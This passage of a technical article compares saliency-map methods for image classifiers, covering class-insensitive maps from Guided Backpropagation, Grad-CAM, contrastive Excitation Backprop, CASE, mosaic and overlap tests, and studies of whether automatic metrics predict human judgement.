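| Occlusion, LIME, SHAP | Nothing; they change the input | Exempt by argument |

The theorem doesn't cover Guided Backpropagation and Deconvolution because what they remove depends on the signal itself, so their backward pass isn't a fixed matrix. For these methods, Sixt and colleagues refer to Nie and colleagues' explanation.

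DeepLIFT provides the clearest evidence that negative shares matter. When Sixt and colleagues changed its rule so that positive and negative shares no longer influenced each other, its maps converged like those of the affected methods. But a few negative entries don't always prevent convergence. A common version of LRP that gives negative shares half the weight of positive ones still converged. A version that gives negative shares more weight converged less on VGG-16, but its maps were noisier.

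A later paper, *Mutual Information Preserving Back-propagation* (2021), also found that Guided Backpropagation, Deconvolution and Deep Taylor Decomposition were insensitive to class. Deep Taylor Decomposition sometimes produced the same map for two classes. In other cases, one of the two maps was blank because the network had given that class a negative score.

Sixt and colleagues suggest that few people noticed the problem because the usual test photographs contain only one kind of object.

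### What Grad-CAM gains and loses by stopping early

Grad-CAM carries gradients back only to the last convolutional layer, so in VGG-16 they cross three dense layers instead of all 16 layers with weights. It also keeps the gradients' signs, so evidence against the class can lower a feature map's weight. The positions come from the feature maps, which the network computes in the forward pass. Weighting these maps differently for each class is enough to move the highlighting, as in the cat-and-dog example.

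Grad-CAM's heatmap is coarse at the last convolutional layer. Earlier layers have finer grids, but *There and Back Again* (2020) reports that Grad-CAM fails at all of them. Selvaraju and colleagues found that its maps became much less class-discriminative towards the shallow layers of a ResNet. One likely reason is that early filters respond to simple patterns such as edges, which a cat and a dog both have. Grad-CAM gives each feature map a single weight for the whole photograph, so a higher weight for an edge filter brightens both animals.

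Guided Grad-CAM adds fine detail to the Grad-CAM heatmap, but it takes that detail from Guided Backpropagation, which draws nearly the same picture for every class. Selvaraju and colleagues say the stripes in their "tiger cat" map are important for predicting that class. If Nie and colleagues are right, Guided Backpropagation would draw the same stripes for "boxer". The heatmap shows that the cat counts towards "tiger cat", but the stripes in the map are weak evidence that the network used the cat's stripes to predict it.

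Sixt and colleagues found a similar split between layers in a version of LRP that uses both positive and negative shares in the dense layers and mainly positive ones in the convolutional layers. On VGG-16, the upper layers could change how bright each area was, but not which details appeared in it.

Methods that avoid convergence can still produce maps too similar to be useful. *CASE* (2025) reports that Grad-CAM often fails to separate a network's top two classes. A method also doesn't have to stop at a coarse layer to avoid convergence. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) describes a method that searches for the smallest set of pixels from which a model can still recognise a class. On a photograph of a sundae, it selected the white scoop for "ice cream" and the brown drizzle for "chocolate sauce". This is only one photograph, but the two regions touch, so a coarse heatmap might well have blurred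 them together.

### Subtracting the evidence for other classes

Contrastive methods compute one map for the target class and another for its rivals, then subtract the second from the first. In the toy network, subtracting the "dog" map from the "cat" map leaves (1, −1). Setting negative values to zero turns this into (1, 0), which marks only the cat.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2016) introduced a method of this kind in *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop*. Excitation Backprop uses the $z^+$ rule, which they describe as a series of random choices. Starting from the class, one picks a unit in the layer below with probability proportional to its positive contribution, then repeats this from the chosen unit down the network. The map shows how likely each position is to be picked.

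In a photograph of a zebra and an elephant, the ordinary "elephant" map also highlighted the zebra. Zhang and colleagues therefore add an imaginary "non-elephant" unit, which has the same weights as the "elephant" unit but with the signs reversed. Evidence against an elephant becomes evidence for a non-elephant, so the $z^+$ rule no longer discards it. One layer below the class score, they subtract the "non-elephant" signal from the "elephant" signal. They then send the difference down in a single pass and keep only the positive part of the map.

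They tested this with the pointing game, which scores only a map's brightest point. The table gives GoogleNet's accuracy on difficult VOC 2007 photographs, where the object filled less than a quarter of the picture and at least one other category was present. Always pointing at the centre would score 42.6%.

| Method | Without contrast | With contrast |
|---|---|---|
| Excitation Backprop | 60.4% | 72.3% |
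| Deconvolution | 49.4% | 67.7% |
| CAM | 61.9% | 61.9% |

Subtracting the map made with reversed weights doesn't help CAM, because CAM's map already includes the negative evidence. Reversing the weights only reverses the map's sign, so the subtraction leaves the brightest point where it was. Deconvolution improves a lot with the same subtraction, so its maps must contain some information about the class, even though they look alike across classes.

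The first column also shows that convergence can be far from complete. If Excitation Backprop without contrast gave the same map for every class, it would be surprising for it to do almost as well as CAM, as it did. There was less blending than in the VGG-16 tests by Sixt and colleagues because GoogleNet has only one dense layer and Zhang and colleagues stopped at an intermediate layer instead of going down to the pixels.

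Contrast also has drawbacks, because it tends to leave only the most distinctive part of an object. When Zhang and colleagues used the maps to draw boxes around the main object in ImageNet photographs, the error rate rose from 38.7% without contrast to 57.0% with it. Selvaraju and colleagues also noticed that the contrastive maps highlighted arbitrary regions for classes that the network predicted but the photograph didn't contain.

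Sixt and colleagues object that subtraction does not fix the underlying problem. In the toy network, the difference between the maps stays at 1 while the part they share grows to 40, so the contrastive map uses an ever smaller fraction of the signal. They expect that a network with more dense layers would again give nearly the same contrastive map for every class.

### Which human results this explains

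The theory explains why people were bad at naming the class from Guided Backpropagation and Deconvolution maps when there was no Grad-CAM heatmap to provide class information. It also fits Guided Backpropagation's good results with masked photographs of animals.

The trust experiment is also consistent with this explanation. Guided Backpropagation maps hardly depend on the class, but they do depend on the trained convolutional filters, which differ between VGG-16 and AlexNet. People could therefore have seen a real difference between the networks without learning anything about the networks' decisions.

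The gap between Deconvolution and Guided Backpropagation in the naming task is harder to explain. Nie and colleagues found that in the trained VGG-16, Deconvolution maps differed slightly more between classes. This finding and the large gain from contrast suggest that Deconvolution maps may have given workers slightly more information about the class. But people may not be able to see a small average distance between the maps' pixels, and neither finding explains why Guided Backpropagation scored below chance.

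The theory also doesn't predict the low score of Integrated Gradients. This method uses true gradients, so its maps shouldn't converge, yet people using them did no better than chance in the map-choice task on animals. DeepLIFT was the only altered backward rule to pass the tests by Sixt and colleagues, but it scored no better than plain gradients. Maps that change with the class can still be unreadable, especially when each photograph shows only one kind of animal.

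Contrastive Excitation Backprop came second in the same experiment. That would fit the idea that subtraction restores information about the class to the map, but the experiment didn't include Excitation Backprop without contrast. Showing people maps from both versions for photographs with two objects would test the idea directly, because the versions differ only in the subtraction.

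## Whether automatic tests predict human judgement

Recruiting new judges for every comparison is slow and expensive, so researchers mostly score attribution methods with programs, which can score thousands of maps. Some researchers hope that these scores could partly replace user studies. For that to work, the scores would have to predict what people can read from a map.

### The pointing game

The pointing game finds the highest point of a map and counts a hit if that point falls on the target object. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) gives the accuracy as

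$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{\text{hits}}{\text{hits} + \text{misses}}$$

averaged over the categories. A variant, the energy-based pointing game, uses the whole map instead of one point. It divides the sum of the map's values inside the object's box by the sum over the whole picture.

Like the naming task, the pointing game needs photographs with at least two objects to detect a method that marks the same object for every class. Even then, it doesn't test what the method does for a class that isn't in the photograph.

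Selvaraju and colleagues therefore changed the test. They made maps for the network's five highest-scoring classes and let the method reject a class if the highest value in its map was below a threshold. Rejecting an absent class counted as a hit. Grad-CAM scored 70.58%, against 60.30% for contrastive Marginal Winning Probability, a version of Excitation Backprop.

A person looking at the maps usually couldn't do the same, because scaling each map for display removes the information the threshold relies on.

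Small details of the scoring also affect the results. Quantus, a software library for evaluating explanations, counts a hit if any pixel tied for the highest value lies on the object. LIME gives every pixel in a patch the same value, so hundreds or thousands can tie. If 300 of 1,000 tied pixels lie on the object, Quantus records a hit, though a viewer would see that most of the patch misses the object. *Playing the network backward* (2026) reports that drawing one of the tied pixels at random removed most of the advantage of LIME and of KernelSHAP, which also uses patches.

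### Mosaics of several classes

Böhle, Fritz and Schiele (2021), in *Convolutional Dynamic Alignment Networks for Interpretable Classifications*, adapted the pointing game to mosaics. They arranged nine small photographs of different classes in a three-by-three grid and measured how much of each map fell on the right tile. For a grid of $n \times n$ tiles, let $P_i$ be the sum of the map's positive values in tile $i$. The score for the class shown in that tile is

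$$s_i = \frac{P_i}{P_1 + P_2 + \dots + P_{n^2}}$$

A perfect map scores 1, and a map spread evenly over the grid scores $1/n^2$.

This test shares a useful property with a balanced naming task. If a method gives the same map for every class in a mosaic, the tiles' scores add up to 1, so their average is $1/n^2$. A conspicuous tile raises its own score and lowers the others by the same total.

Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022), in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, ran the test with two-by-two grids on the networks VGG11 and ResNet-18, using only photographs that the network had classified with at least 99% confidence. Guided Backpropagation, plain gradients and Integrated Gradients did badly when they traced the score back to the pixels. The positive values of the gradient-based maps were nearly as likely to fall outside the right tile as inside it. At the last convolutional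 layer, where Grad-CAM normally works, Integrated Gradients did about as well as Grad-CAM. Much of Grad-CAM's usual lead therefore comes from explaining only the top of the network, which is easier.

Blurring also helped a great deal. On VGG11, blurred Integrated Gradients maps at the pixel level scored higher than Grad-CAM at the last layer. To see how blurring can raise the score, suppose the four pixels of the correct tile have the values 5, −4, 5 and −4, and the pixels of another tile have −5, 4, −5 and 4. The positive values sum to 10 and 8, so the correct tile gets only 56% of the positive total. Averaging within each tile gives 0.5 and −0.5, so the correct tile gets 100%.

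The unblurred map already contained the class information, but as fine speckle that a person would struggle to add up by eye. That may partly explain why people using Integrated Gradients did no better than chance on photographs of animals. Blurred maps might be easier to read, but the blur with which they beat Grad-CAM was wider than a whole tile and would smear a horse and its rider together.

Mosaics work less well as a test when tiles show similar classes, such as two breeds of dog. The network may use features of one dog as evidence for the other, and a faithful map would then mark both. Rao and colleagues therefore built a stricter test, called DiFull, in which each tile has its own classifier that the other tiles can't affect. They put the same class in two opposite corners and used each method to explain only one of the copies.

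Grad-CAM marked both copies because it averages the gradients over the whole picture. The gradient-based methods, including Guided Backpropagation, were almost perfect because the gradient for a disconnected tile is zero. Yet people can't name the class from Guided Backpropagation's maps. Grad-CAM's mistake wouldn't affect a naming task, because a judge who sees two highlighted dogs still answers "dog".

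### Overlap between maps for competing labels

Class sensitivity can also be measured on ordinary photographs, without boxes or mosaics. *CASE* compares the maps for a network's two highest-scoring classes. For each map, a program keeps the 5% of pixels with the highest values and calculates what share of them the two maps have in common:

$$F = \frac{\text{number of shared top pixels}}{\text{number of top pixels in each map}}$$

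A method passes if a Wilcoxon signed-rank test shows that its median overlap is below 50%. The experiment drew 1,000 photographs per network and dataset and kept those the network classified correctly. The table gives the results for ImageNet, including those for the paper's own method, also called CASE.

| Method | ConvNeXt | DenseNet-201 | ResNet-50 | VGG-19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CASE | pass | pass | pass | pass |
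| ScoreCAM | pass | pass | pass | fail |
| Grad-CAM++ | pass | pass | fail | pass |
| LayerCAM | pass | pass | fail | fail |
| Grad-CAM | fail | pass | fail | fail |
| Ablation-CAM | fail | pass | fail | fail |

Few of these results were close. All the passes had $p$ below 0.0001, except Grad-CAM++ on ConvNeXt at 0.018. The failures had $p$ values of 1, except Grad-CAM on ConvNeXt at 0.87.

The test is easy to pass. A method could pass even if its two maps usually shared 40% of their top pixels, whereas two random sets, each covering 5% of the image, would share only about 5% of their pixels. ScoreCAM passed on ResNet-50, although *CASE* describes its maps for that network as often looking identical or absent. But failing doesn't necessarily mean a method is flawed, because faithful maps for two similar animals may well look alike.

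The result also depends on the layer. Every method passed on DenseNet's last convolutional layer, where fewer than 20 feature maps were active for a typical class. Only CASE and ScoreCAM passed on the normalisation layer just before the classifier.

### How CASE makes the maps differ

CASE starts from the gradient $\gamma_u$ of the target class score with respect to the last feature maps. It averages the gradients of the three classes that the network most often confuses with the target, and writes the average as $\bar\gamma$. Then it removes the part of $\gamma_u$ that points in the same direction:

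$$\gamma_u^{\perp} = \gamma_u - \frac{\langle \gamma_u, \bar\gamma \rangle}{\lVert \bar\gamma \rVert^2}\, \bar\gamma$$

The remainder replaces the gradient in the weighted sum of feature maps.

Suppose one feature map responds to grey fur and another to blue eyes. Their gradients are (3, 2) for "husky" and (3, 1) for "wolf", and each class is the other's only rival. Ordinary weights would highlight both fur and eyes for both animals. CASE changes the "husky" weights to (−0.3, 0.9) and the "wolf" weights to about (0.46, −0.69), so the husky map shows only the eyes and the wolf map shows only the fur.

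The maps now look completely different, although the network uses almost the same evidence for both classes. The correction changes the cosine similarity of their gradients from 0.96 to −0.96. When two classes are each other's only rival, the correction always reverses the sign of the cosine, so the more alike the original gradients are, the more opposed the corrected ones become. The real method averages three rivals, which weakens the effect, but *CASE* reports that using one rival gave similar results. Part of the method's good score on the overlap test therefore comes from the correction itself.

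Scaling can also turn a small difference between two classes into a bright map. The experimenters checked 4,774 maps, and in every one the remainder was at least a ten-thousandth of the original gradient. That rules out maps made from almost nothing, but a map based on 1% of the gradient would pass the check and look as strong as any other after scaling.

To test faithfulness, the experimenters blanked out the top 5% of pixels and recorded how far the probability of the class fell. With CASE, it fell by 20.5 percentage points on ConvNeXt, 11.6 on DenseNet, 14.1 on ResNet and 13.2 on VGG. Grad-CAM's figures were 19.2, 11.3, 13.6 and 13.3, none significantly different from CASE's. On VGG, LayerCAM (15.4) and ScoreCAM (14.7) did significantly better than CASE. The paper's text says Grad-CAM++ did too, but its table puts Grad-CAM++ at 10.2, significantly below CASE.

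The tests used no human judges, so whether people could name more classes from CASE maps remains unknown. In the husky example, people would also need to know that blue eyes suggest a husky.

### "Why this class?" and "why not that one?"

In *Rethinking Saliency Maps*, Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2026) sort maps by the question they answer. The question can be about one class ("Why husky?") or compare two ("Why husky and not shih-tzu?"). Either kind can also be about groups of classes, as in "Why dog?" or "Why car and not truck?"

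This helps explain why people find some faithful maps hard to use. A judge in a two-category task has to choose between the classes, but an ordinary map shows only the evidence for one of them. If grey fur counts towards both "husky" and "wolf", both maps should highlight it.

For comparative questions, Elisha and colleagues adapt Grad-CAM by taking the gradient of one class score minus the other. With the husky numbers, "Why husky and not wolf?" gives fur and eyes the weights (0, 1), and the reverse question gives them (0, −1). Only the eyes matter, because fur raises both scores equally. CASE marks the fur for "wolf" even though fur doesn't favour a wolf over a husky.

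Elisha and colleagues object that most existing metrics cover only the first kind of question. Deletion, for example, removes the most highlighted pixels and tracks the target class's score. A map could do well on it without showing what separates that class from its nearest rival. They also criticise earlier comparative metrics, because one leaves out the rival class's score and two others multiply the classes' probabilities and depend on a threshold that doesn't suit maps with few zeros.

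They propose four replacements, one each for comparing two classes, comparing a class with the rest of its group, explaining a group, and comparing two groups. The first of these starts with a map of the evidence for the runner-up $B$ over the predicted class $A$. A program blacks out the top 10%, 20% and so on up to 90% of the pixels, and calculates

$$\text{CCS} = \text{AUC}_\alpha\left[f_A(x_\alpha) - f_B(x_\alpha)\right]$$

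Here $x_\alpha$ is the photograph with the top share $\alpha$ of its pixels removed, $f$ is the probability of a class, and AUC is the area under the resulting curve. Removing the evidence for $B$ should increase $A$'s lead over $B$. The formula doesn't subtract $A$'s original lead, so a confident prediction can raise the score of every method.

The table compares this score with Deletion for ResNet-50 on ImageNet. Lower is better for Deletion.

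| Method | CCS | Deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Iterated Integrated Attributions | 25.07 | 11.41 |
| Grad-CAM | 22.64 | 14.73 |
| ScoreCAM | 22.10 | 14.59 |
| SHAP | 15.91 | 20.29 |
| Integrated Gradients | 13.48 | 18.45 |

The two columns rank the methods in nearly the same order, with only close neighbours changing places, so the new score leads to similar conclusions about them. The distinction between the questions is still useful. Elisha and colleagues didn't test their framework on people, though they call it human-aligned.

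### Three comparisons with people

In HIVE, Kim and colleagues found no meaningful relationship between judges' choices among four maps and three measures of how well the maps localised the object. This is unsurprising if judges mostly chose the brightest map, because localisation scores usually stay the same when a whole map becomes brighter or dimmer.

In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) gave participants a different task, which was to decide whether a network had labelled a photograph correctly. Participants saw the photograph, the label and the network's confidence. Some also saw a heatmap from Grad-CAM or from Extremal Perturbation, which searches for the pixels that best preserve the class score. The researchers compared people's accuracy with three localisation scores for 150 correctly classified photographs from each of two datasets.

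The strongest correlations were for Grad-CAM on ImageNet, at 0.22 for overlap with the object's box, 0.21 for the pointing game, and 0.15 for a pass-or-fail version of the overlap score. The other correlations, including those for Grad-CAM on photographs of dogs, were between −0.12 and 0.07. A correlation of 0.22 accounts for only 5% of the variation between photographs.

The true correlation could be somewhat stronger, because the study guaranteed only two viewers for each photograph-heatmap pair. Suppose people's real accuracy averages 80% and varies between photographs with a standard deviation of 20 points. With two answers per photograph, even a perfect predictor would reach a correlation of only about 0.63. The observed 0.22 would correspond to a true correlation of about 0.35, which is still too weak for an automatic test to replace a user study.

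People may also have made little use of the heatmaps. Across all the ImageNet photographs in the study, including deliberately manipulated ones, they were right 72.4% of the time without a heatmap, 72.6% with Grad-CAM, and 72.1% with a heatmap that marked the most eye-catching object without using the classifier. Better localisation can't help much if people mostly solve the task by looking at the photograph.

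*What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?* (Kares, Speith and colleagues, 2025) made people rely more on the maps. Its participants, graduates in information and communication technology, saw three photographs of one ImageNet class with their saliency maps. They estimated how often ResNet-50 classified that class correctly, then predicted which of six further photographs it would classify correctly. Each person did this for 12 classes, using the same attribution method throughout. The analysis covered 166 people.

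| Method | Best on, out of seven metrics | Energy-based pointing game | Average error of accuracy estimate | Wrong predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guided Backpropagation | 4 | 0.44 | 20.3 points | 39% |
| Grad-CAM | 2 | 0.39 | 18.1 points | 37% |
| LIME | 1 | 0.41 | 21.3 points | 40% |

Guided Backpropagation did best on the metrics, including the only one for localisation, but Grad-CAM led to better accuracy estimates than Guided Backpropagation or LIME. The difference between Grad-CAM and Guided Backpropagation wasn't significant for wrong predictions. Grad-CAM may have benefited from the display, because its heatmap lay over a clear copy of the photograph. LIME's background was faint and Guided Backpropagation had none, though everyone could see the original photographs above the maps.

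Guided Backpropagation did best on localisation, but localisation scores can miss whether a map depends on the class it is meant to explain. Most ImageNet photographs have one main object, so a map that outlines the object falls inside the right box even if the map would look the same for any other class.

Kares and colleagues also tested, within each method, whether people estimated accuracy better for classes with better metric scores. The energy-based pointing game was the closest to a useful proxy, with significant results for Grad-CAM and Guided Backpropagation but not for LIME. For Grad-CAM, a score 0.1 higher went with an estimate 1.4 points closer to the truth. For several other metrics, better scores went with worse estimates. For example, people did better with maps that changed more when the input changed slightly, which researchers normally count as a fault.

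These results come from only 12 classes, and the statistical model accounted for differences between people but not between classes. An easy class could have both well-placed maps and an accuracy that is easy to guess. Kares and colleagues note that their positive result for the energy-based pointing game conflicts with an earlier study by Colin and colleagues.

### The method and its reader

One reply is that automatic tests and human tests aren't supposed to agree, because human tests measure the reader as well as the method. People often failed to find the right BagNet map, but this isn't evidence that BagNet's maps are wrong. A metric that predicted such failures would be a worse measure of faithfulness.

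This is a good defence of tests like DiFull, which check a map against what the network could possibly have used. It works less well for the pointing game and other localisation scores, which compare a map with a box that a person drew. If a network recognises trains by their rails, a faithful map will point outside the box drawn around the train and fail the pointing game. These scores depend on a person's assumption about where the evidence should be, so they don't measure the method alone.

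The reply also doesn't support claims about users. If a paper presents a method as a way for people to understand a classifier, its tests need to include people.

However, none of the three studies that count against automatic tests compared a measure of class sensitivity, such as the overlap in *CASE*, with people's success at naming the target class. All three concentrated on localisation or other properties of single maps, and two of them did not ask people to tell two classes apart. A measure of class sensitivity could predict human judgement better than the measures they tested.

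### Why different maps aren't enough

Automatic tests and human judgement have at least one firm connection. If the maps for the two classes look identical, judges can't be expected to beat 50% in a balanced two-category task, so the maps must differ for people to succeed.

But two maps can differ without people being able to tell which class each one explains. In the toy network whose maps merged over four steps, the "cat" map was (41, 40) and the "dog" map (40, 41), with the cat on the left and the dog on the right. The highest point is on the correct animal both times, so the method passes the pointing game. If a program keeps the top half of each map, the overlap is zero, which is the best possible result on a test like the one in *CASE*. Yet a judge would see two grey rectangles that look identical. The mosaic score is 50.6%, where chance is 50%, which is closer to the judge's experience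 because the score depends on how large the difference is.

Even an obvious difference between two maps won't help judges who don't know which class it favours, and it can mislead them. If a network treats riders as strong evidence for "horse", the "horse" map may highlight the rider while the "person" map highlights the saddle. A program would find almost no overlap between these maps, but most judges would name the wrong class for both.
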